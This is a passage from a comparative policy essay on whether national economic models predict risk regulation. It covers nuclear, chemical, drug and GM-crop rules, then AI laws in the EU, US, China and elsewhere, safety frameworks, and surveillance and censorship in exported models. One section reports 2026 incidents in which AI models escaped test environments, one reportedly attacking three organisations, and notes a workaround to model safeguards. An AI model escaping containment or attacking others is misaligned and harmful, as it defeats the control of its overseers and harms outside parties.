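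Reactors cost about as much to build in West Germany and Sweden as in the United States, where they cost about 30 per cent more than in Japan and 80 per cent more than in France. Costs thus differed considerably among the three coordinated economies, West Germany, Sweden and Japan. The United States and West Germany both had federal governments and accessible courts, and these features predict the legal battles better than whether an economy was liberal or coordinated.

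Germany's response to the delays fits the theory better. In 1982 the main reactor manufacturer, the state authorities and the inspectors began licensing a "convoy" of six similar reactors, with each inspection agency reviewing one aspect of the design for the whole group. They did this by agreement, without changing the law. Utilities completed three of the six, and those three were the last German reactors to close, in April 2023.

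Sweden and the United States have both changed direction on nuclear power without moving from one type of economy to the other. In a 1980 referendum, Swedish voters chose to finish a programme of 12 reactors and then phase out nuclear power, but in 2010 parliament again allowed utilities to replace old reactors. In 2025 the White House ordered faster reactor licensing and set a goal of 300 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to meet demand from AI, according to ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025).

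### Different procedures, similar limits on chemicals

Chemicals allow a cleaner comparison because several countries sometimes learned of the same danger at the same time. In 1974 an American company reported that workers who made the plastic PVC had died of a rare liver cancer, which researchers linked to the gas vinyl chloride. The American workplace safety agency proposed banning any detectable exposure. Manufacturers said at public hearings that they could not comply, and the agency instead set a limit of one part per million, averaged over eight hours. The manufacturers sued and lost, then met the limit.

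Joseph Badaracco's *Loading the Dice* (1985) contrasts this fight with more cooperative talks in Britain, France, West Germany and Japan. In 1978 the European Community agreed on a limit of three parts per million, averaged over a year. The American limit was stricter, but both were far below the 500 parts per million the United States had previously allowed.

Steven Kelman found a similar pattern in *Regulating America, Regulating Sweden* (1981), a study of workplace safety. Swedish officials worked out rules with unions and employers, while American officials faced both in court, but the two agencies mostly chose similar, fairly protective rules. Enforcement differed more, since American inspectors imposed fines and Swedish inspectors mostly gave advice. *Controlling Chemicals* (1985), by Ronald Brickman, Sheila Jasanoff and Thomas Ilgen, also found that the United States and three European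 countries differed much more in how they made decisions than in what they decided.

Outcomes for medicines did differ between countries for a time. After the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in Europe, the US Congress required companies in 1962 to prove that new medicines worked. West Germany, where the drug was developed, passed a comparable law only in 1976. The pharmacologist William Wardell showed in 1973 that many new medicines had reached British patients earlier than American ones.

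That gap did not last. AIDS patients campaigned for faster approvals in the 1980s, and a 1992 law let the American regulator charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. For new medicines approved between 2001 and 2010, Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (2012) that the first review took a median of 303 days in the United States and 366 in the European Union. The United States had become the faster of the two while remaining a liberal market economy.

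### Genetically modified crops

American and European governments disagreed from the start about whether genetically modified crops needed their own rules. In 1986 the White House decided that agencies could regulate them under existing laws, according to the features of each product. The European Community passed a separate law in 1990 that applied to organisms because of how they were made.

In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Jasanoff traces such choices to *civic epistemologies*, the habits societies use to test claims to public knowledge. In her account, Americans expect rival experts to challenge each other in the open, Britons trust people with a record of public service, and Germans trust committees that represent all the relevant points of view. The German habits fit the coordinated type of economy, and the American habits fit the liberal type. Britain fits less well, because it is also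 a liberal economy but settles technical disputes differently from the United States.

These habits do not predict how strict the rules will be. American campaigners sued over genetically modified food, as they had over reactors, but in 2000 a federal court upheld the government's decision not to require special approval. The European Union, by contrast, approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. British supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products in 1999, so resistance extended beyond coordinated economies.

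Timing probably mattered. In March 1996, after years of saying beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". The first large shipments of genetically modified American soybeans reached Europe that autumn. Although BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, it gave Europeans a reason to doubt officials who said a new food was safe.

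### A reversal without a change of type

The political scientist David Vogel thinks modified crops were part of a much wider change. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), which he summarised for The Regulatory Review, he argues that the United States was usually stricter than Europe from 1960 to 1990, for example on pesticides, car emissions and new drugs. He argues that Europe was usually stricter after 1990, for example on beef hormones, modified crops, chemicals and hazardous materials in electronics.

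If Vogel is right, a country's type of economy cannot determine how strictly it regulates risk, because Germany remained a coordinated economy and the United States a liberal one throughout. He offers three other causes. Europeans became more alarmed about risks than Americans did. American parties became polarised over regulation, while many European conservatives still supported it. American officials also increasingly had to assess risks in detail before making a rule, while European officials could act under the *precautionary principle*, which permits restrictions before scientists have settled how large a risk is.

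The third cause has a problem with timing. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) points out that American presidents had introduced cost-benefit reviews of regulation at least a decade before 1990, and that the European Union adopted similar reviews from 2001. European institutions also changed somewhat, because the European Union took over much of the work of national regulators as it built a single market. An institutional explanation of the reversal may therefore still be possible, but it would have to be about the European Union rather than how German or Swedish firms coordinate.

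### A random sample of risks

The bigger dispute is whether the reversal happened at all. Vogel chose well-known cases, which may not be typical. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) instead used a random sample of 100 risks from a list of 2,878 it had compiled from published studies. For each year from 1970 to 2004, it scored a risk +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter and 0 if the two were equal or impossible to rank.

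| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equal throughout | 33 |
| Europe always stricter | 11 |
| United States always stricter | 9 |
| Shift towards a stricter Europe | 21 |
| Shift towards a stricter United States | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

The average score over all risks and years was −0.02, or 0.04 when Hammitt and colleagues gave more weight to the scores they were surer of. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. To see how small the change over time was, count one point for a move between "equal" and "stricter" and two points for a complete reversal. Of the 21 risks that shifted towards Europe, 16 moved one point and five moved two. Of the 14 that shifted towards the United States, 13 moved one point and one moved two. The average score therefore changed by

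(16 + 2 × 5 − 13 − 2 × 1) ÷ 100 = 0.11,

on a scale that runs from −1 to +1. Chance could also have produced the imbalance, since 35 coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 about three times in ten.

Some features of the method favour a finding of no difference. The 33 "equal" risks include 12 for which the researchers found no rules on either side. The researchers also gave every risk the same weight, however many people it harmed, and compared the rules as written rather than as enforced. However, old American rules were easier to find than old European ones, which could bias the results towards a difference by making the United States look stricter in the early years than it was.

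Wiener and colleagues stress that only five of the 100 risks showed a complete reversal from a stricter United States to a stricter Europe. This is a demanding test of Vogel's claim because it excludes the other 16 risks that moved in the same direction. Vogel replied that he meant important risks caused by business, but business caused at least 80 of the sampled risks, and only 6 per cent of those showed complete reversals. His claim is also contradicted by some of the deadliest risks, since American rules on tobacco and fine-particle air pollution were stricter than Europe's after 1990.

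The sample is better evidence than Vogel's cases about regulation in general, and it shows that neither the United States nor Europe was consistently stricter. Vogel's cases may still be more relevant to AI, which is also a prominent risk created mainly by companies. On either account, knowing a country's institutional model would have helped little in predicting how strict its rules were. *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) tested political and legal systems as explanations, along with risk perceptions, trade protection and the merits of each case, and none fully explained the pattern.

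Morag-Levine, in *The History of Precaution*, observes that Vogel's book and the one Wiener edited both define precaution as strictness and reject regulatory traditions as an explanation for differences in it. Traditions could therefore still explain procedure, such as who takes part in a decision and where the losers can appeal. The evidence on reactors, chemicals and crops suggests that they do, although courts and federalism matter at least as much as whether an economy is liberal or coordinated.

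### What accidents change

Wiener and colleagues attribute many differences in strictness to particular crises and the people and institutions involved in each. But the same accident can have different effects in different countries. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to Sweden's referendum, while France kept building reactors. In the United States, orders for new reactors had already stopped.

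The number of victims does not reliably predict safety rules either. Thalidomide harmed few American children because Frances Kelsey, an official at the drug regulator, had refused to approve it. Yet Congress acted long before West Germany did, partly because Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill. The scandal gave him the votes he needed to require stricter testing, although his original concern had been high prices.

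Historians also tend to study the accidents that changed the law, which makes accidents look more influential than they are. Fuel melted in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in October 1966, but no national anti-nuclear movement existed to campaign over it, and American utilities ordered 30 reactors the following year.

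## Do national models predict AI safety rules?

AI developers had accidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations, as Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Legislators had mostly written their AI laws for released products, so it was unclear whether those laws covered damage a model did during a test.

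The table compares the main rules for advanced AI in December 2026. It sorts harms into violations of individual rights, threats to public order, and catastrophic risk (mass casualties or enormous damage).

| Regime | Binding or voluntary | Before or after release | Who enforces | Which harms count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding | Both, but no prior approval of models | The Commission for general-purpose models, mostly national authorities for other systems | Individual rights and catastrophic risk |
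| United States, federal | Voluntary testing; export controls can bind single companies | Testing before release; controls at any time | National Security Agency (NSA) and Commerce Department | Catastrophic risk, mainly cyberattacks |
| California, New York and Illinois | Binding duties to disclose | Both | State officials | Catastrophic risk |
| China | Binding | Both, with registration before release | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Public order first, then individual rights |
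| Japan | Duty to cooperate, without penalties | Mostly after | Ministries, through guidance and publicity | Mainly individual rights |
| South Korea | Binding, with small fines | Both | Science ministry | Individual rights and the safety of the largest models |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary for models; existing laws bind users | Testing before release; existing laws after | Existing regulators | Individual rights by law, catastrophic risk by voluntary testing |

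### Europe regulates uses as well as models

The EU's AI Act directly limits some of the goals that AI can be deployed to pursue. Since February 2025 it has banned software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A German call centre therefore cannot lawfully use AI to infer its employees' emotions outside those exceptions, while many American employers can. Other uses, such as sorting job applicants or managing staff, count as high-risk. Providers of such systems must assess the risks, document the systems, allow for human oversight and keep monitoring them after sale.

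Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 regulation then revised the timetable for several of these duties. In the meantime, works councils and data protection law probably limit a German employer's hiring software more than the AI Act does.

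Separate duties have applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. All developers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Stricter rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which singles out four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and weapons (chemical, biological and nuclear).

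The Commission does not approve models before release, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is higher. For Anthropic, a fine based on 2025 revenue could reach about $138 million. A fine imposed in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue, which is several times larger.

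The summer's incidents are the first test of these powers. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers have contested this reading, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). If the lawyers are right, the Commission has little power over a model that escapes before its launch, although it can recall one that millions of people already use.

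### American requests, orders and state laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up voluntary testing. The NSA measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

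The test is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

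The government also acted without a framework in June. A company had warned officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The workaround gave access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain an export licence before letting any foreign national use the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

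The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls unprecedented. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, and a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none.

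The department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and dropped the requirement four days later, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the agreement). The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). OpenAI complied, and with a rival's products offline, it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. The government's approach that month was therefore less voluntary than the order's text.

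American states have passed binding laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

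SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, and it is partly meant to gather evidence for later laws, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). The first important piece of evidence was OpenAI's incident, which the law did not cover, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. One likely reason is that SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured. The EU's law is very different from California's but has a similar gap.

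New York's RAISE Act requires the same kind of framework and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act was expected to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three laws.

The federal government has tried to block state AI laws. After the December 2025 order against these laws, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as Pillsbury (2026) notes. In June 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the House drafted a bill to override certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

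In November a report for California's governor recommended that the state set minimum standards, require independent testing both during training and after release, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). If adopted, these recommendations would give a state in a liberal market economy stronger powers over AI development than the Commission has.

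### China, South Korea, Japan and Britain

China requires public AI services to register and undergo content tests before release. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 generative AI services. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, visibly and in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for these labels.

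China's rules on generative AI do not cover models that a company uses only internally, so a factory can use an unregistered one. This exemption fits a government that wants rapid industrial adoption and control of public speech. Chinese law also protects individuals, as in 2022 rules that require delivery platforms to respect workers' pay and rest when an algorithm assigns orders. Catastrophic risk appears mainly in guidance, such as a 2025 government framework that discusses loss of control and weapons but creates no penalties.

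South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the European law, it has stricter rules for sensitive uses, such as hiring, lending and health care, and it requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must also assess and reduce safety risks. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

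Under Japan's 2025 act, companies are expected to cooperate with the government, but the act contains no penalties for those that do not. Officials can request information, investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, give guidance and publish what they find. A company with a valuable reputation in Japan may take these powers seriously, but the anonymous operator of a foreign website has little reason to. Other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply.

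Britain has no general AI law and relies on existing regulators. For example, the data protection authority can act against a hiring system that misuses personal data. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models before release if their developers agree, but it cannot stop a release. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. Two years later, Prabhakar and colleagues described Britain's approach as still based on existing regulators.

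### The typology fails on strictness and does better on procedure

Germany and Japan are Hall and Soskice's standard examples of coordinated economies, but their AI rules differ on nearly every point in the table. In Germany, a developer that ignores a serious risk could be fined a share of its worldwide revenue, while in Japan it would face mainly bad publicity. Ireland, a liberal economy, is under the same EU AI Act as Germany. EU membership therefore predicts a country's rules for AI models much better than its type of economy does.

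Germany's government wanted different rules from the ones it got. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the AI Act, Germany, France and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Japan later chose a similar approach. If Germany had legislated alone, its rules might look more like Japan's, as expected of two coordinated economies, but one negotiating position is weak evidence of what law Germany would have passed.

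The two liberal economies are more similar at the national level, since both the American and British governments test models by agreement with developers. But American states have passed laws on frontier AI that have no British equivalent, and Britain has not forced a developer to withdraw a model, as the Commerce Department in effect did. An order from a cabinet secretary to one company, with no new law and doubtful legal authority, looks more like what a state-led economy would do.

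China fits its type best. The government requires approval before AI systems are released to the public, treats public order as the main harm and largely exempts internal industrial use. However, any government that censors its newspapers would probably want to control chatbots, even if it left investment to private banks. The Chinese rules may therefore reflect one-party rule more than state direction of the economy. China has both, so its example alone is not enough to tell which one explains the rules.

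For earlier technologies, national models were a better guide to how governments made decisions than to how strict they were, and AI looks similar. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice. Japan relies on guidance and cooperation, as its ministries long have with other industries. Americans went to court over Colorado's law and the Anthropic order. Britain is again the exception. It is a liberal economy, but its officials and developers have mostly reached agreement in private.

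Prabhakar and colleagues warn against judging a country by its best-known law, because a detailed voluntary guide may address the same problem as a statute without creating a legal duty. They compare the texts of rules and do not measure enforcement. That omission matters for the table, where one fine is suspended, one testing framework is secret and the Commission has yet to open its first investigation.

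### Companies, rivals, parties, opinion and accidents

Having leading AI companies does not consistently lead governments to adopt lighter rules. The wish to protect such companies could explain the US federal government's opposition to state laws, and the hopes that France and Germany had for Mistral and Aleph Alpha in 2023. But California has more leading developers than anywhere else and passed the first American law on frontier safety, while Japan has few and chose one of the lightest regimes. China has several and requires registration. A home industry gives a government something to lose from strict rules, but also more power to make developers obey them.

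Rivalry between the United States and China explains the timing of American policy better than the American national model does. The US government first treated rivalry as a reason to remove rules so that American companies would win. Once models became good at finding software flaws, it treated rivalry as a reason to control who could use them. According to i24NEWS's *Military use, cyberattacks and political messaging* (2026), the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign travel by AI experts and withholding its most advanced models from other countries. Since rivalry can justify both loose and tight rules, it predicts little unless one also knows what officials think the latest models can do.

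Party control affects AI rules in the United States. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order in January 2025, and Democrats govern all three states with frontier AI laws. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* finds that AI bills in Democratic states focus on funding and economic development, while those in Republican and divided states focus on product safety. The three frontier laws suggest nearly the opposite pattern, so party may predict which states regulate the largest models but not which regulate AI in general.

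The June 2026 order also shows the limits of the party explanation. It "drastically shifts the administration's stance", according to Cameron's headline in Scientific American (2026), even though the president had not changed. Democratic control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027 will be a better test. It could lead to a federal standard and closer ties with Europe, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). The president could still veto a bill.

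Public opinion predicts AI safety rules poorly across countries. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, among the highest shares in the survey. South Koreans were the least worried, at 16 per cent. Yet South Korea has a comprehensive AI law and the United States does not. Worried voters may still matter within a country, by making it politically safer for a governor to take on a large industry.

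The summer's accidents came after most of these laws, so they cannot explain why the regimes differed. In this case, institutions affected what officials could do quickly more than how worried they were. The accidents led to similar demands for more control in Brussels and Sacramento, but the Commission could send questions under an existing law, whereas California's governor asked experts how to fill the gaps in a law that had not applied.

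### What company safety frameworks contain

In a company safety framework, a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Under a typical framework, a company might commit to adding stronger protection against theft and misuse before releasing a model that can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon.

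At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish such frameworks. By December 2025, the research group METR counted 12 companies that had published one. Nine were American (counting Google DeepMind under its owner), and Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates had one each. France's Mistral and China's Zhipu made the promise in Seoul but were not on METR's list.

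Closeness to the frontier explains this list poorly. Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates had published frameworks although their models were well behind the best, while DeepSeek, whose models were much closer, had not. Nationality looks more important, but the American companies also faced American journalists, campaigners and employees who asked for such documents. By late 2025, California had also passed a law that would soon require them.

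The quality of companies' safety work varies almost as much within the United States as between countries. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, had experts grade eight companies in December 2025.

| Company | Home country of owner | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C |
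| xAI | United States | D |
| Meta | United States | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− |

The Chinese companies did worse on average, but two of the five American ones got the same grade as two of the three Chinese ones. Competing at the frontier did not ensure a good grade either, since xAI did so and got a D. The three leaders were also all founded by people who took an early interest in the dangers of very advanced AI.

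These grades cover safety practice as a whole and depend heavily on what companies publish, so a Chinese developer that gives its test results to a regulator gets less credit than an American one that publishes them online. Assessors also disagree. In July 2025, SaferAI, a French organisation that rates companies' risk management, gave Anthropic 35 per cent and OpenAI 33 per cent, but placed Meta (22 per cent) slightly above Google DeepMind (20 per cent). Neither assessment included a developer with a European owner, so they cannot show whether European companies write better frameworks.

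Being near the frontier may affect what companies are willing to promise. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. A company that is years behind can promise to stop at a dangerous threshold without giving anything up, since it does not expect to reach that threshold soon. A strict framework from such a company is therefore weaker evidence of caution than the same framework from a leading company.

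### Are the rules becoming more alike?

The case for convergence rests mainly on these frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should write and publish them. California and New York require almost the same document, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for a similar document and incident reports. Developers also save money by writing one framework for every market. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many of them to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are based. If they do, three states could set the rule for the whole country.

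Some American proposals go beyond European law. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, a draft federal bill known as the GAAIA would require an independent third-party assessment, whereas the EU regime relies on the manufacturer's own declaration that its product complies. Meanwhile, the EU was postponing requirements for high-risk systems. If both trends continue, the usual contrast between a strict Europe and a permissive America will become less accurate, as it did for several earlier technologies.

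The case that the rules diverge is stronger for enforcement. For the same failure to manage a serious risk, a large developer might face a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars in the EU, $1 million in California, $20,000 in South Korea and none under Japan's AI act. The rules also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, but the same model falls below the Californian and South Korean thresholds.

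China's rules remain the furthest from the others, because a developer could meet every Californian requirement and still fail China's tests of political content. Diplomacy has not brought the countries together either. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the 2025 Paris AI summit, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, as moving further apart.

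Even where the rules agree, national institutions may have had little to do with it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. Legislators in California, New York and the EU then made similar documents a legal requirement. They were regulating the same few companies and could draw on the same examples.

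## Do exported AI systems carry the goals of the country that built them?

Most countries buy, use and regulate AI built by companies in the United States or China. If those companies decided what their systems were for, importing countries would import foreign goals too, and their own institutions would matter less. How much the maker decides depends on the product. A system that matches faces against a watch list has few other uses, so its maker has fixed much of its purpose before a police force buys it. A general-purpose language model leaves the buyer far more choice, although its developer can still train it to avoid certain subjects or slant its answers.

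### Who sells surveillance AI, and who buys it

Trade statistics have no category for AI, so Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled their own record of sales for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025). They began with 1,300 sources cited in a 2019 report on AI surveillance, 313 of which described a deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the firms in that report, and of other firms from a list of 2,878 surveillance AI companies. Software picked out likely sales and people checked them. The final record has 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, in which firms from 36 countries sold to customers in 136 countries.

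Chinese firms made 250 of these deals and American firms 215. To check whether China just exports a lot of everything, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with 16 other categories of advanced goods, such as those related to robots and drones. Exporters in general were 35.6 percentage points less likely to sell a given country surveillance AI than goods from one of the other categories, but China was 11.8 points more likely. No other exporter had as large an advantage in surveillance AI.

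| Average number of surveillance AI deals per buying country | Established democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| All sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Chinese sellers | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| American sellers | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Established democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as other countries, but they are also richer and import more of every kind of advanced technology. After accounting for this, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were about 3 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI. The difference was 22 points for Chinese exports, and there was no clear difference for American exports.

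American firms' own restrictions do not seem to explain the contrast. Three of the 23 American sellers (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced limits on such sales, but the earliest announcement came in 2018, and American exports had favoured democracies even more strongly before then. A more serious problem is that the record depends on announcements. If American firms are less willing to publicise a sale to an autocrat, their exports will appear to favour democracies more than they do.

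### Did the buyers want it, or did China push it?

Beraja and colleagues also found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the chance of a purchase that year by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases had not risen in the years before the unrest, and established democracies showed no such pattern. The result is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level without controls for each country's own trend. Unrest is also defined broadly, to include news reports of investigations and official disapproval as well as protests.

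This timing suggests that buyers' own needs drove many of the purchases. A government facing protests looks for tools to control them, and Chinese firms have suitable products partly because Chinese police bought similar ones after unrest at home. The same governments imported more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, but Chinese investment in their infrastructure did not rise, so the purchases were not just part of a general increase in Chinese involvement. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy surveillance AI.

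The seller may still have influenced these purchases. Beijing could subsidise exports to friendly governments, or salespeople could approach ministries when unrest breaks out. Beraja and colleagues could not test for subsidies. They found no clear rise in American sales, and conclude that governments facing unrest want Chinese technology in particular. But their estimates for American sales are also positive, and too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

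Outcomes after the purchases also depended on the buyer. In autocracies and weak democracies, buying more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest was associated with a decline in election quality. The estimate for American surveillance AI was similar but less certain. Established democracies that bought Chinese systems had no such decline. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the technology caused the decline, since a government that wants more control may both buy cameras and harass the opposition.

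### Political restrictions in Chinese language models

A language model's answers can be political even when its buyer has no political aim. Many Chinese developers release *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These models attract buyers partly because of their price. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026 and found that it cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

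In September 2025, CAISI reported that three earlier DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. Most answers did not contain such narratives. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 followed them in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The White House had instructed CAISI in its AI plan to look for foreign influence in Chinese models, so CAISI was not a neutral judge. CAISI's summary does not include a matching test for the American government's narratives.

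Independent researchers have found similar restrictions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, while the five American models refused less than 3 per cent of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

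Training text could explain these differences, since Chinese censors have removed much political material from the Chinese internet. But the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between the same model's answers in Chinese and English. The gap between Chinese and American models was also considerably smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu think government regulation is probably an important cause, though they say their comparison cannot prove it.

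In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test. They asked four Chinese and four American models, in English, for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, varying only the place names and the word for the government from one request to the next.

| Share of requests refused | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
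|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models refused 60 per cent of requests to organise people, compared with 33 per cent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media likewise found that censors cared more about posts that could bring people together than about criticism. The models therefore seem to reflect a specific aim of the Chinese state as well as general caution.

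The restrictions can also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) put 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories to four Chinese models. When Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was asked how Australia views the international order, its answer soon turned to the Communist Party's commitment to peaceful development. On the ten most affected topics, content about China displaced much of the answer in 24 per cent of English responses and 59 per cent of Mandarin ones. The Mandarin share ranged widely between models, from about 14 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen to 83 per cent for Kimi, although Qwen was the worst of the four on questions about Taiwan. Another AI model scored the answers, and CEIAS asked each question only once in each language.

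### Do the restrictions travel with the model?

A developer can build a restriction into the model itself or into the online service that runs it. Only the first kind remains when a foreign company downloads the model and runs it on its own computers. Liu and colleagues could not tell the two kinds of restriction apart. CEIAS reached the models through an American service that passes requests to various hosts, which may add their own instructions.

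*R1dacted* (2025) provides better evidence. It tested DeepSeek's R1 model with more than 10,000 prompts and, according to CEIAS, found the restrictions in a copy that the researchers ran themselves. Some of the restrictions also passed to smaller models trained on R1's answers. A company could therefore inherit Chinese restrictions from a model without a Chinese name.

For many purposes, an exported model's political restrictions hardly matter. A Kenyan insurer that uses Qwen to summarise claims will rarely ask it about Taiwan, and the insurer will choose the system's purpose. The restrictions matter more to a newspaper, a school or a foreign ministry. They can also affect tasks that don't seem political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. CEIAS also cites tests by the security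 company CrowdStrike in which politically sensitive details, such as a mention of Tibet, made serious flaws in R1's code up to 50 per cent more likely.

### American models have values too

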